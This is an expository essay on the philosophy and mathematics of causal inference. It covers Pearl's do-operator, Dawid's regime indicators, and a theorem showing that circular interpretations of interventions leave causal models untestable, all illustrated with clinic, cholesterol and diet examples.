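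It can also constrain the effects of existing treatments. Suppose a treatment affects Y only through X, and all effects are linear. If one more unit of the treatment changes X by a, and one more unit of X changes Y by b, that unit of treatment changes Y by a × b. A weight programme that got half its participants to a healthy weight, and did nothing else, would lower the average risk by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If b is zero, the programme doesn't change the risk, however much weight people lose. Pearl's example is a salesman with a miracle drug that reduces obesity. If you know that obesity affects nothing you care about, you can send him away without asking how the drug works. Researchers can also measure b in a trial of an old diet, then predict a new diet's effect on Y from a short trial of how much weight people lose on it.

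These calculations assume that the treatment works only through weight, but the three methods in the towns also have other effects. If everyone who dieted, exercised or had surgery reached a healthy weight, the formula would predict a benefit of 3 points for each method. The actual changes are a benefit of 2 points for diet, a benefit of 6 for exercise and a loss of 2 for surgery. So the prediction is useful for planning only when someone knows the side effects, and Hernán and Taubman complain that researchers usually leave them out.

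Pearl's third use of do(x) is as a step in a derivation. Suppose a hidden factor makes some people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the hidden factor doesn't affect tar directly, researchers can still work out the effect of smoking on cancer from observational data. They combine the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer. The derivation includes do(tar), even though nobody can set the amount of tar in a person's lungs, but the final formula doesn't. Pearl compares do(tar) to the complex numbers that mathematicians use to prove results about real ones.

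### Testing a claim about something nobody can do

The same derivation provides a test. Suppose that half of a population follows a diet that may prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure, and that 80% of the dieters have low blood pressure, compared with 20% of the others. The records show these stroke rates:

| | Low blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| On the diet | 4% | 10% |
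| Not on the diet | 8% | 14% |

At either level of blood pressure, the dieters have fewer strokes. In the model, this is because a hidden factor, perhaps an interest in health, makes people both diet and avoid strokes. Averaging each column over dieters and others gives a stroke rate of 6% under do(low blood pressure) and 12% under do(high blood pressure). The diet should therefore produce a stroke rate of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2%, against 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.8% without it. In the records, 5.2% of dieters and 12.8% of the others have strokes, so under the model more than half of the apparent benefit is due to the hidden factor.

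Researchers can randomise the diet, though not blood pressure. If the trial doesn't find about 7.2% and 10.8%, something in the model is wrong. Pearl likens this to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers first detected through its influence on the orbit of Uranus. Researchers can also test a model without an experiment. If it implies that adjusting for either of two sets of variables will give the same effect, they can calculate both estimates and compare them.

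Such tests are genuine, but they test the whole model, not just its figure for do(low blood pressure). Suppose there is no hidden factor, and the diet also prevents strokes in ways other than lowering blood pressure. The trial will then find 5.2% and 12.8%, which refutes the model. The 6% figure for do(low blood pressure) is still correct, because it comes from comparing people with the same diet, which is fair in both models. In other cases, a false model may pass because two mistakes cancel out.

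Hernán's side could accept every step of this test, because the trial compares two treatments that someone can give. They could add that passing it supports the model's predictions about this diet, but not its predictions about drugs or surgery that change blood pressure by other routes. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, quote a proposal to address this by randomly assigning people to several treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If health improves by similar amounts on all of them, it is reasonable to credit the weight loss. In the invented towns, such a trial would show that there is no single effect to report. For real treatments, the answer depends on the data, not on anyone's definition of a cause.

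Pearl compares researchers who refuse to consider do(obesity) to a reinforcement learning program without a causal model. Such a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest reward, and it can predict the results of actions it has tried. It can't predict the results of an action it has never tried, or even determine whether they follow from what it has already learned.

### Race and sex

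VanderWeele explains why treatments seem easier to think about than states. We can easily imagine the rest of the world staying the same if a patient had taken pill A instead of pill B. But if yesterday had been ten degrees cooler, the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns might have had to be different too. Pearl answers that do(temperature) holds all of those fixed.

Sex and race raise the same problem in a harder form. Pearl writes in *Causation without Manipulation* that most people accept the sentence "Mary would not have gotten pregnant had she been a man", though they have no idea what else would have been different. They are less comfortable with the claim that Mary would earn more if she were a man, because her education and self-esteem might also have been different, and these affect her salary. Pearl answers the question with a model that has arrows from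 sex to education and from education to salary. The model also separates the effect of sex on hiring through education and training from its direct effect, which employers could remove by making decisions without knowing applicants' sex.

Someone who insists on treatments can study part of this by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. But the treatment is then the name the employer reads, and the result doesn't tell us how Mary would have fared if she had grown up as a boy. Weinberger argues that neither framework settles what to say here. Pearl also needs do(sex) to be well defined, and it is debatable whether even Lady Nature could change a person's sex and nothing else. With race, one would first have to decide whether to change skin colour, ancestry or how other people treat the person. These are versions in much the same sense as diet and surgery.

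### Dawid's regimes

The Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid also starts from actions that someone could take, but he doesn't use potential outcomes. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) describes causal inference as "assisted decision making". Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs two probability distributions for how long it will last, one if they take the aspirin and one if they don't. They don't need to suppose that both outcomes exist when only one can ever be observed. Other people's headaches are useful evidence if they are similar enough to their own, and so are their own past headaches, which may give a different answer. Dawid concludes that there is no objective distribution to discover.

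To connect data with decisions, Dawid adds a variable F, called a regime indicator, that indicates how X got its value. In the clinic's case, F = 1 means that somebody gives the patient the drug, and F = 0 means that somebody withholds it. The third value, ∅, which Dawid calls "idle", means that patients take the drug or not as they normally would. F has no probabilities of its own because it stands for a choice that someone makes.

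The simplest way to get from observing to acting is to assume that Y is independent of F given X:

Y ⫫ F | X

This means that once we know whether a patient took the drug, it makes no difference to their chance of recovery whether somebody gave it to them or they took it of their own accord. If it is true, the clinic's records are enough, and 72% of patients will recover when everyone gets the drug. The doctor who thinks that the drug makes people exercise is committed to this assumption. The colleague, who thinks that exercisers seek out the drug, rejects it and makes two others:

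Z ⫫ F

Y ⫫ F | (X, Z)

Whether or not the clinic steps in, the share of patients who exercise stays the same, and so does the recovery rate among patients with the same exercise habits and treatment. The colleague gets 60% by combining that share with those recovery rates.

Dawid shows what such assumptions require by separating the treatment a patient was going to receive from the treatment they do receive. Seeing that a patient took the drug also tells us that they were going to take it. Half of the clinic's patients take the drug when left alone, and if the clinic gives it to them, 72% recover, as in the records. The other half mostly don't exercise, and if the clinic gives them the drug, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48% recover. If the clinic gives everyone the drug, the recovery rate is 60%. Y ⫫ F | X would be true if both groups recovered at the same rate. Dawid calls this condition ignorability.

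No amount of undisturbed data can test ignorability, because it never includes patients who were going to refuse the drug and received it anyway. Dawid says it would be rash to assume ignorability without a good argument, and the most convincing one, in his view, is that a randomising device decided who got the treatment. The argument also relies on a weaker form of consistency. Patients who were going to take the drug must have the same chance of recovery whether they take it themselves or somebody gives it to them. This is a claim about probabilities in a group, so it doesn't require each person to have the same outcome either way.

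Although Dawid gives F one value for "treat", we can divide it into "post the pills" and "send a nurse". Then X = 1 for everybody in both regimes, but the colleague's claim that Z is independent of F may be true when the pills are posted and false when a nurse is sent. Versions of treatment become different regimes, and for each one somebody has to argue, as they should, that the probabilities in the records carry over. The two doctors could therefore agree about every patient in the records and still need to discuss whether those probabilities would hold if nurses were sent.

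### Reading causes off a graph

Dawid thinks that ordinary causal graphs hide these assumptions. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) warns that directed acyclic graphs, the loop-free graphs of causal Bayesian networks, seem to let researchers draw causal conclusions from independencies in observational data. He argues that this practice needs more justification than it usually gets. A graph that correctly describes an undisturbed system may not describe it correctly after someone intervenes.

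Dawid solves this by drawing F in the graph, with an arrow to the variable that someone might set. The causal content then lies in the missing arrows. If there is no arrow from F to Y, intervening on X affects Y only through X. The other arrows have no causal meaning of their own. In one of Dawid's examples, an arrow runs from Z to X, but the graph is equally compatible with Z causing X and with something else causing both. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) surveys the ways people use such graphs to represent causes and again recommends this one as the cleanest.

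The two doctors' graphs fit the undisturbed records equally well, but they have different implications once F is added. In the colleague's graph, exercise and F each have an arrow to the drug, and no arrow links them. This v-structure implies that exercise is independent of F. In the other doctor's graph, arrows run from F to the drug and from the drug to exercise, so exercise depends on F until we know who took the drug. Data from both regimes could therefore distinguish them, if the graph describes how the clinic hands out the pills.

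Pearl introduced explicit intervention variables of this kind in 1993 and then mostly stopped drawing them, which puzzles Dawid. Dawid maintains that one of Pearl's causal Bayesian networks means exactly the same as a graph with a regime indicator for every variable. He disagrees with Pearl about what the graph should show, because he thinks Pearl's version is easily confused with a graph that only describes undisturbed data. Zoh and colleagues, who include Dawid, complain more generally that in popular causal frameworks some attention goes to how the symbols behave, less to how they relate to the world, and little to the assumptions.

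Pearl has criticised Dawid's strictness since 2000, when Dawid objected to counterfactuals because nobody can observe them. Pearl agreed that the final claims should be testable, but not that every intermediate step must be. Pearl wrote in 2019 that a strict enough empiricist would have to avoid dividing by negative numbers, because no object can be divided into a negative number of pieces. *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) describes Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs. In a response with the same title as the original paper, Dawid (2022) replied that Pearl's attachment to graphs without regime indicators had led him to misunderstand the proposal. Dawid also discussed whether one could understand causality without manipulation.

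Pearl argues most clearly for leaving out the regimes in the 2015 discussion. The modeller asks of each variable only which others it "listens to", and can use the answers to predict the effects of an enormous number of interventions. Scientists would otherwise need "a new system of equations for every nuance of implementation". Dawid's approach doesn't require quite that much, since a single graph can cover any regime that satisfies its independencies. But Pearl's simplification depends on treating posting the pills and sending a nurse as the same intervention until someone notices a difference.

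Regime indicators do not settle this for the clinic either, because F = 1 is only a label until someone specifies what the staff do. If it means that nurses bring the pills, and 80% of patients then exercise, up from half, the colleague's claim that Z ⫫ F is false. If it means whatever gets the drug to everyone without affecting exercise, the colleague can reply that the nurses' visits did not count as F = 1.

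## Why an intervention defined by the model cannot test the model

As long as the colleague can reply that the staff did something other than F = 1, no recovery rate can count against the model. Jørgensen and colleagues present the same difficulty in a short dialogue about two quantities, which avoids any dispute about nurses or habits.

No amount of undisturbed data can settle which way the arrow between A and B points. Sofia, one of the two speakers, holds that A causes B. In her model, B is A plus independent noise, so setting B to 5 should leave A with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The other speaker finds a way to make B equal 5. It works every time, but A is also 1 every time instead of varying around zero. Sofia keeps her model and replies that the other speaker intervened on A as well as on B.

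She may well be right. Many ways of changing one thing also change another, and a quantity that suddenly gets stuck at 1 looks as if somebody has tampered with it. But she could have given the same reply if A had varied around 3, or if its variance had doubled. She would accept a result as a case of changing B alone only if it matched her prediction.

Someone who thinks that B causes A can do the same. On that view, setting B to 5 should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, so the experiment contradicts this model too, and its defender can also blame an unintended intervention on A. Here is how each side would describe four possible results:

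| What the experimenter finds | If A causes B | If B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| B is 5; A has mean 0 and variance 1 | do(B = 5) | B set to 5, and a new rule for A |
| B is 5; A has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5 | B set to 5, and a new rule for A | do(B = 5) |
| B is 5; A is 1 | do(A = 1, B = 5) | do(A = 1, B = 5) |
| B is 1 higher on average; A and the noise are as before | A new rule for B | New rules for both |

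The two models predict different results when only B changes, but a single experiment doesn't decide between them, because they also differ on which experiments change only B.

Researchers often assume that experiments can distinguish between models that observational data cannot. In *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026), a program proposes a causal model, and an adversary chooses the interventions most likely to expose its errors. The model survives only if it matches the real system on all of them. The paper notes that survival certifies a match only for the kinds of intervention the adversary may try. But if the model's defender could decide after each round which intervention had taken place, as Sofia does, the adversary would never win.

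### What the talk of "intervening on B" runs together

Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things that the dialogue mixes up. They start with a set of actions, including leaving the system alone, and each action has a probability distribution over what people can measure. For the clinic, the other actions might be posting the pills and sending nurses with them, and the measurements might be step counts, blood tests and doctors' notes. This part of the framework has no graph and no mention of causes. They also treat the distributions as known exactly, so there is no sampling error.

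A representation turns the raw measurements into the variables of interest. The clinic might count a patient as exercising if they average more than 7,000 steps a day, and as taking the drug if a blood test finds enough of it. Someone has to choose these thresholds, and a different choice gives different variables.

The model is a causal Bayesian network over those variables. Jørgensen and colleagues call it compatible if its observational distribution is the one the variables actually have when nobody acts. Both doctors' models are compatible with the clinic's records.

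The last ingredient is the interpretation, a rule that takes an action and a list of the interventions the model is supposed to cover, and picks out the ones that the action counts as. It can pick several or none, and it must pick none for leaving the system alone. Their example of why a model needs such a rule is a variable that records whether a patient has had a cataract operation. Different surgeons can perform the operation in different places, at different times and with slightly different equipment, so setting the variable to "yes" does not single out one physical process. Nothing in the network determines which of these processes count.

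With all four in place, one can say exactly what it means for a model to get interventions right. A model is interventionally valid, for a given list of interventions and a given interpretation, if the following holds for every action a and every intervention d on the list:

if a counts as d, then Pₐ(v) = P(v | d)

Here Pₐ(v) is the distribution that the action really produces, and P(v | d) is the one that the model predicts for the intervention.

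Because of the "if", an action that does not count as anything on the list cannot make the model invalid. If the only possible action is to leave the system alone, every compatible model is valid. A model can also be valid for a small set of actions and become invalid when someone invents a new one.

### Reproducing the data is easy

Validity is different from being able to reproduce every result after the fact. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a network and a set of its interventions emulate a system if the network has the system's observational distribution and each action can be paired with an intervention in the set that yields the action's distribution. Any pairing that matches the distributions is allowed.

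Suppose that when the clinic posts the pills, half the patients exercise and 60% recover, and that when it sends nurses, 80% exercise and 72% recover. Everyone takes the drug in both cases, and recovery depends on the drug and exercise as before. The colleague, who thinks exercisers seek out the drug, represents posting as do(X = 1) and sending nurses as an intervention that also raises the share of exercisers to 0.8. The other doctor, who thinks the drug makes people exercise, represents sending nurses as do(X = 1) and posting as an intervention that also changes how patients respond to the drug, so that only half of those who take it exercise. Both models reproduce everything the clinic has seen, but the doctors still disagree about what the drug does to exercise.

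A network can emulate almost any system if the model defines the interventions. Any distribution factorises along an acyclic graph that links every pair of variables. For each action, one can therefore calculate the probability of each variable given its parents and define an intervention that sets those probabilities as the new rules. The only condition is that every action changes the distribution. If there is more than one variable, several such graphs work. Saying that a network emulates a system therefore adds no information about the system beyond the distributions that the actions produce.

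So a causal model must not only emulate but also come with an interpretation that someone could have applied before fitting it to the results.

### Copying the model's definition

An obvious way to get an interpretation is to use the definition of an intervention that the model already contains. An action in the world could count as an intervention if it does to the real quantities what the intervention does to the variables. Jørgensen and colleagues spell this out as three conditions:

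1. each variable that the intervention changes has, under the action, the probabilities given its parents that the new rule specifies;
2. every other variable has the probabilities given its parents that the model's original rule specifies;
3. the distribution under the action factorises along the model's graph, so the action has not created any dependencies that the graph rules out.

Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network has the same form. The conditions also sound like good experimental practice. An action in the clinic counts as do(X = 1) only if every patient takes the drug and the mechanisms that determine exercise and recovery stay the same.

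The trouble is that an action meets the three conditions exactly when the model's prediction comes true. Suppose an action meets them. By the third condition, the distribution it produces is a product of factors, one for each variable given its parents. By the first, the factors for the changed variables are the new rules, and by the second, all the other factors are the old rules. The model calculates its prediction by multiplying these same factors, so the action produces the predicted distribution. Conversely, if an action produces the predicted distribution, it meets the conditions, because that distribution factorises along the graph, with the new rules for the changed variables and the old rules for the rest.

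In the clinic, the distribution under any action is

Pₐ(z, x, y) = Pₐ(z) × Pₐ(x | z) × Pₐ(y | x, z)

To check whether the action counts as do(X = 1) in the colleague's model, we have to find out whether half the patients exercise, whether all of them take the drug, and whether 80% of exercisers and 40% of the others recover. Anyone who has found this out already knows that the recovery rate is 60%.

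A model is valid if every action that counts as one of its interventions has the predicted result. Under this interpretation, an action counts only if it has the predicted result. So every model that fits the undisturbed data is valid, whatever its arrows and whichever interventions are modeled, and no experiment can contradict the predictions its arrows add. Jørgensen and colleagues call the interpretation circular, and conclude that under it there is nothing causal about a causal Bayesian network.

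Baumgartner's regress and Woodward's worry about Pearl's surgery pointed in this direction, but the proof is new, and it covers every model that fits the data, including ridiculous ones. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss two networks for fire and smoke, one in which fire causes smoke and one in which smoke causes fire. Either can represent any joint distribution of the two. Suppose somebody fills a room with smoke from a theatre's smoke machine and no fire breaks out. The second network predicts that fire will be as common as it usually is where there is smoke, but under the circular interpretation this result does not count against it. The probability of fire given smoke was lower than the model's rule specifies, so whoever switched on the machine must also have intervened on fire, which means the machine did not carry out do(smoke = yes).

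Bareinboim and colleagues reject the second network because of "our understanding of the world". That seems right, but part of that understanding is that smoke machines have no hidden way of preventing fires. We know this before we switch the machine on, and we do not infer it from the network.

The same goes for the clinic. A model in which recovery leads people to take the drug predicts a recovery rate of 45% under do(X = 1). If the clinic tries posting the pills, sending nurses and putting the drug in the water, and never gets 45%, a defender of this model can conclude that the clinic has never carried out do(X = 1).

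### No predictions in advance

The circular interpretation also makes a model useless for planning. Suppose the clinic's manager wants to know what will happen if nurses deliver the pills, which nobody has tried yet. The colleague's model gives 60% for do(X = 1), 72% if the share of exercisers also rises to 0.8, and other figures for other combinations of new rules. The manager can't tell which of these interventions the nurses' visits will be until the results are in, which is too late for planning.

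Jørgensen and colleagues write in their conclusion that, without a stated interpretation, it is unclear how a causal model could predict the effect of an action unless someone has already observed the system under that action. They compare this with the statistician George Box's 1966 remark about regression that the way to learn what happens when you interfere with a system is to interfere with it. Box was warning people who had only observational data, but under the circular interpretation his warning applies equally to people with a causal graph.

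Counting the simplest explanation as the right one does not rescue the model, because how simple an explanation is depends on the graph. The nurses' visits need one new rule in one doctor's model and two in the other's, so the doctors will disagree about how simple the visits were. Galles and Pearl's distance between possible worlds also relies on counting interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that if the model supplies the distances, the result is the circular interpretation again.

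Giving up the do-operator does not remove the problem either. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* shows how to answer a question about aspirin with ordinary probability alone. It uses one set of variables for people who choose their own dose and another for people who are assigned one. It explicitly assumes that headaches are equally severe to begin with in both settings, and that a given dose has the same effect on a headache of given severity. These assumptions are clear, but the equations are the same whether the second setting is a particular trial with particular volunteers, which could show that the assumptions are false, or any setting in which the assumptions hold, which could not.

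### Five things to want from an interpretation

Perhaps the circular interpretation is just a bad choice, and a little thought would turn up a better one. Jørgensen and colleagues list five properties that a sensible interpretation might be expected to have:

- If an action counts as an intervention, the variables that the intervention changes really do follow the new rules.
- If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention on the list, it counts as that intervention.
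- An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
- Whether an action counts as a particular intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- If an action produces a distribution that does not factorise along the graph, it does not count as any intervention.

They treat following the new rules as an essential property and consider only interpretations that have it. If some patients do not take the drug, the clinic has not carried out do(X = 1). For interventions that set a variable to a constant, Galles and Pearl named this principle effectiveness.

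Of the five properties, I think the easiest to doubt is that every action that behaves like an intervention counts as one. It seems reasonable when the clinic hands out pills and the shares of exercisers and recoveries are exactly what the model predicts for do(X = 1). But suppose that Sofia's opponent sets B to 5, disconnects whatever normally produces A, and connects a random number generator with the same mean and variance. The data look exactly like Sofia's prediction for do(B = 5), so the action counts as do(B = 5) under this property, although the opponent has replaced two mechanisms. Anyone who takes Pearl's talk of physical mechanisms seriously should hesitate to accept that.

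The rule against counting one action as two different interventions prevents contradictory predictions. If the nurses' visits counted both as do(X = 1) and as do(X = 1) with more exercise, the colleague's model would predict recovery rates of both 60% and 72% for the same visits, and at least one prediction would be wrong.

Independence from the rest of the list means that adding interventions to the list does not change how an action is classified. Suppose one paper considers only interventions on the drug, and counts posting the pills as do(X = 1). If a second paper uses the same model and also considers interventions on exercise, posting the pills should still count as do(X = 1).

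The factorisation property reflects the decision not to let interventions change the graph. For example, Pearl's policy of turning the sprinkler off whenever it rains makes the sprinkler depend on rain within each season. Changing the rules along the original arrows cannot create that dependence, so the policy does not count as an intervention in that model.

### Why they cannot all hold without circularity

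Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an interpretation has all of these properties, except perhaps the one about following the new rules, it agrees with the circular interpretation about every action that changes the distribution. The interpretation must therefore have that property for those actions.

One direction is immediate. An action that counts as an intervention under the circular interpretation has produced the distribution that the model predicts. Actions that behave like an intervention count as that intervention, so this action also counts under the other interpretation.

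For the other direction, we have to show that no other actions count as interventions. Suppose an interpretation with these properties counts some action a as an intervention d. We want to show that a produced what the model predicts for d.

1. Since a counts as an intervention, its distribution factorises along the graph. Otherwise it would not count as anything.
2. We can therefore read off the rule that each variable follows under a, given its parents. Let b be the intervention that installs all of these rules at once. The model's prediction for b is then exactly the distribution that a produced.
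3. Add b to the list of interventions that the model covers. This is allowed because a changed the distribution, so b does too, and any change of rules that alters the distribution is an intervention.
4. Since a behaves exactly like b, it counts as b.
5. Adding b to the list makes no difference to whether a counts as d, so a still counts as d.
6. Now a counts as both b and d, so the model must predict the same distribution for both.
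7. The prediction for b is what a produced, so the prediction for d is also what a produced.

So under any such interpretation, an action counts as an intervention only if the model's prediction for it comes true, which is the circular interpretation again.

Suppose the clinic's manager insists that sending nurses counts as do(X = 1), and wants to use the visits to test the colleague's model, which predicts that 60% of patients will recover under do(X = 1). The nurses visit, 80% of the patients exercise, and 72% recover. The colleague points out that the model also covers an intervention that sets X to 1 and gives exercise a probability of 0.8, and that the visits had exactly the result predicted for it. If the manager agrees that an action counts as whichever intervention it behaves like, the visits were that intervention. If the manager also agrees that mentioning this intervention cannot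 change what the visits were, they are still do(X = 1). But the model predicts 72% recovery for one intervention and 60% for the other, and the manager has agreed that no action can be both. The manager must therefore either accept that the visits were not do(X = 1) or give up one of the other claims.

The theorem holds mainly because the intervention b can be as complicated as necessary. It can give every variable in the model a new rule that depends on its parents in any way, so it can reproduce any distribution that factorises along the graph. If a modeller insists that an experiment changed only one variable, the theorem still allows a description in which it changed several.

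The theorem does not cover actions that leave the distribution unchanged, such as posting a leaflet that nobody reads. Every intervention in the model changes the distribution, so the requirement to count actions as what they behave like does not limit how to classify the leaflet. An interpretation could count it as do(X = 1), and the colleague's model would then be invalid, because the recovery rate would stay at 45%. The property that the proof did not use excludes this classification, because half the patients still do not take the drug. The same reasoning excludes every other intervention, so an interpretation with all five properties is exactly the circular one.

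### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that causal models are untestable under interpretations with a particular combination of properties, not that they are untestable in general. We can give up any of these properties, and Jørgensen and colleagues construct interpretations that do so, under which models can fail a test.

An interpretation can also be as simple as the statement that posting the pills, and nothing else, is do(X = 1). If the clinic posts the pills and 72% recover, the colleague's model is not valid under this interpretation. The colleague may still say that the post must have affected exercise somehow, but that is now openly a proposal to change the interpretation. In terms of the theorem, the clinic has given up the idea that an action counts as whatever it behaves like, because it counts posting the pills as do(X = 1) even though the result looked like do(X =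 1) plus more exercise.

A failed test of this kind does not show whether the model or the interpretation is wrong, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge. But it does show that at least one of them is, and the doctors can look for other evidence about each.

The theorem also does not show that scientists reason in circles. That depends on their grounds for rejecting an experiment. The colleague's excuse about the nurses is circular if the only evidence that the nurses got people exercising is that the model's prediction was wrong. It is not circular if the nurses' notes record that they spent ten minutes with each patient talking about walking, or if the same talk without any pills raised exercise from 50% to 80% in another clinic. The colleague would then have had a reason to reject the experiment even if the recovery rate had been 60%. Similarly, most people would not call using the smoke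 machine an intervention on fire, whether or not a fire broke out.

Randomised trials can avoid circularity in the same way, because the organisers usually decide how to assign the treatment before they have any results. If they toss a coin for each patient, the coin determines who should get the drug, and neither doctor can redefine the toss after seeing who recovered. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) discusses a common reading of causal graphs, on which a missing arrow from a treatment to an outcome means that no randomised trial of that treatment will find a significant difference in the outcome. On this reading, experiments can refute a graph, but the reading only works for variables that people know how to randomise. The paper gives sex and race as examples that may not qualify. Nobody has a procedure like the coin toss for assigning people a race,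 so people who disagree about a missing arrow from race to some outcome may also disagree about what would test it.

The circular interpretation is sometimes harmless. Jørgensen and colleagues mention artificial neural networks, in which each unit computes its activation from the activations of other units. The programmers wrote the network as a set of such equations, so a researcher who overwrites one activation is literally carrying out the surgery. Other causal models of the same network also pass under the circular interpretation, but researchers already know from the program which model to use and are not relying on the experiment to choose it. Pearl's proposal to check the do-calculus on a computer simulation was easy to satisfy for the same reason. Jørgensen and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions, since in most fields no level of description makes it obvious what counts as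 an intervention. The clinic's doctors have no program to consult, and the direction of the arrow between exercise and the drug is one of the things they want the experiment to settle.

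## Rules for matching actions to interventions that let a model fail

The two doctors therefore need to agree on a non-circular interpretation before the clinic acts. Jørgensen and colleagues work out several, each lacking at least one of the properties in the theorem.

### Total cholesterol

The test case they use most comes from an earlier paper, Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In this hypothetical case, researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give very different results.

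In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other low. Heart disease affects 10% of people with high HDL and low LDL, but 80% of people with low HDL and high LDL. A drug that gives everyone a medium total could therefore lead to either rate, so Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would yield one of the two rates, and its results would not show that another drug might yield the other. Among untreated people with a medium total, the rate is 61%, because they are a mixture of both groups.

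If heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, how the drug worked would not matter for heart disease. It would still affect the rate of another disease in the example, which HDL also causes.

Jørgensen and colleagues replace the categories with stylised numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so a negative value means below average. Heart disease is a score equal to 2 × LDL − HDL plus independent noise of variance 1. The researchers record only this score and total cholesterol, TC = LDL + HDL.

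In undisturbed data, TC has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the score, so the average score at a given level of TC is TC/2. The researchers draw an arrow from TC to heart disease and use TC/2 as the mean in the rule for heart disease. Their model therefore predicts that raising mean TC by 1 will raise the mean score by 0.5.

Suppose that treatments can raise mean LDL by any amount x and mean HDL by any amount y. Mean TC then rises by x + y, and the mean score by 2x − y. Here are three ways to raise mean TC by 1:

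| Rise in mean LDL | Rise in mean HDL | Rise in mean score | Counts as an intervention on TC alone, on the circular interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

If a treatment raises only LDL, the average score at any given level of TC is 1.5 higher than before. On the circular interpretation, the treatment has therefore changed the rule for heart disease as well as the rule for TC. Only treatments that raise LDL and HDL equally count as interventions on TC alone, and the model is right about those.

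### Counting only perfect interventions

One way to let the model fail is to consider only perfect interventions, which make each variable they change independent of its parents. On the interpretation that Jørgensen and colleagues define, an action counts as an intervention if:

1. the intervention is perfect;
2. the variables that it changes really do follow the new rules;
3. every other variable either has no parents and keeps its old distribution, or still depends on its parents;
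4. the resulting distribution factorises along the graph.

This gives up the property that an action counts as any intervention it behaves like. A treatment that raises only LDL behaves exactly like an intervention with new rules for both TC and heart disease. That intervention is not perfect, because heart disease still depends on TC under its new rule, so the treatment does not count as that intervention. The treatment does count as raising mean TC by 1, because TC has the right distribution and the heart disease score still depends on TC. The model predicts that the mean score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2, so the model fails. The researchers can discover this without knowing that there are two kinds of cholesterol.

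In a model with separate variables for LDL and HDL, a treatment that changes both variables counts as a perfect intervention on both, and the model correctly predicts the score. So in this example, under this interpretation, the crude model fails and the model that generated the numbers passes.

It is less helpful in the clinic. When nurses bring the pills, everyone takes the drug and 80% of patients exercise. Exercise has no parents in the colleague's model and its distribution has changed, so under the third condition the visits do not count as do(X = 1) alone. They count as do(X = 1) combined with an exercise share of 0.8, and the model correctly gives a recovery rate of 72% for that combination.

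The other doctor's model, in which the arrow runs from the drug to exercise, is protected from failure in the same way when the clinic posts the pills. Once everyone takes the drug, exercise cannot vary with it, so exercise no longer depends on its parent. Posting therefore counts as setting both the drug and the share of exercisers, and the model correctly gives 60%. Both models pass on both actions, so the results bring the doctors no closer to agreement.

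A model fails under this interpretation when an action makes one variable independent of its parents and also changes another variable's rule but leaves it dependent on its parents. Suppose the clinic posts the pills and also serves better meals, which add 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of recovery. Exercise stays the same and recovery still depends on it, so the action counts as do(X = 1). The colleague's model predicts that 60% will recover, but 70% do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, any action with this kind of mixed effect makes a model fail for some list of interventions.

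An action that alters a dependence without removing it does not count as an intervention. If the drug becomes cheaper and more patients take it, drug-taking still depends on exercise. The model makes no prediction about the price cut, so the price cut cannot refute it.

### Counting every action that sets the target

Under a stricter interpretation, which we can call the target interpretation, an action counts as an intervention if the target variables follow the new rules, their old rules no longer fit, and the distribution factorises along the graph. It doesn't matter what happens to the variables that the intervention was supposed to leave alone.

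The requirement that the old rules no longer fit prevents some silly classifications. Suppose the clinic withdraws the drug, so nobody takes it. Without the requirement, the withdrawal would count as an intervention that changes the recovery rate only for patients on the drug, because no such patients would be left to show otherwise.

On the target interpretation, one action can count as several interventions with different predictions. In the colleague's model, the nurses' visits count as do(X = 1), as raising the share of exercisers to 0.8, and as doing both. The model predicts a recovery rate of 60% for the drug alone, 62.4% for exercise alone and 72% for the combination. Only the prediction for the combination is correct, so the model fails if either of the other two is on the list of interventions it is supposed to cover.

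The other doctor's model fails too. Posting the pills counts as do(X = 1), and the model predicts that 72% will recover, but only 60% do. No model of these three variables can pass if the clinic can take both actions and do(X = 1) is on the list, because each model makes one prediction for do(X = 1) and the two actions have different results.

Total cholesterol has the same problem, since all three treatments in the table count as raising mean TC by 1 and a single prediction can't fit them all. Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes TC, doesn't help. The model's average TC at a given score is then one sixth of the score, so raising the mean score by 1 should raise mean TC by about 0.17. But a treatment that raises mean LDL by 0.5 raises the mean score by 1 and mean TC by 0.5. TC and the score are correlated, so a model that fits the undisturbed data needs an arrow between them,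 and neither direction works. Researchers who try to learn causal graphs from data usually assume that some graph is correct for the variables they have chosen. Dawid called this a strong assumption, and it is false for TC and the heart disease score.

Splitting TC into LDL and HDL does not solve the problem under the target interpretation. A treatment that raises both counts as an intervention on LDL alone, for which the finer model predicts no change in HDL. So even the model that generated the numbers fails, merely because some treatments affect both. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that both interpretations may rule out causal models of sensible variables if the set of possible actions is large.

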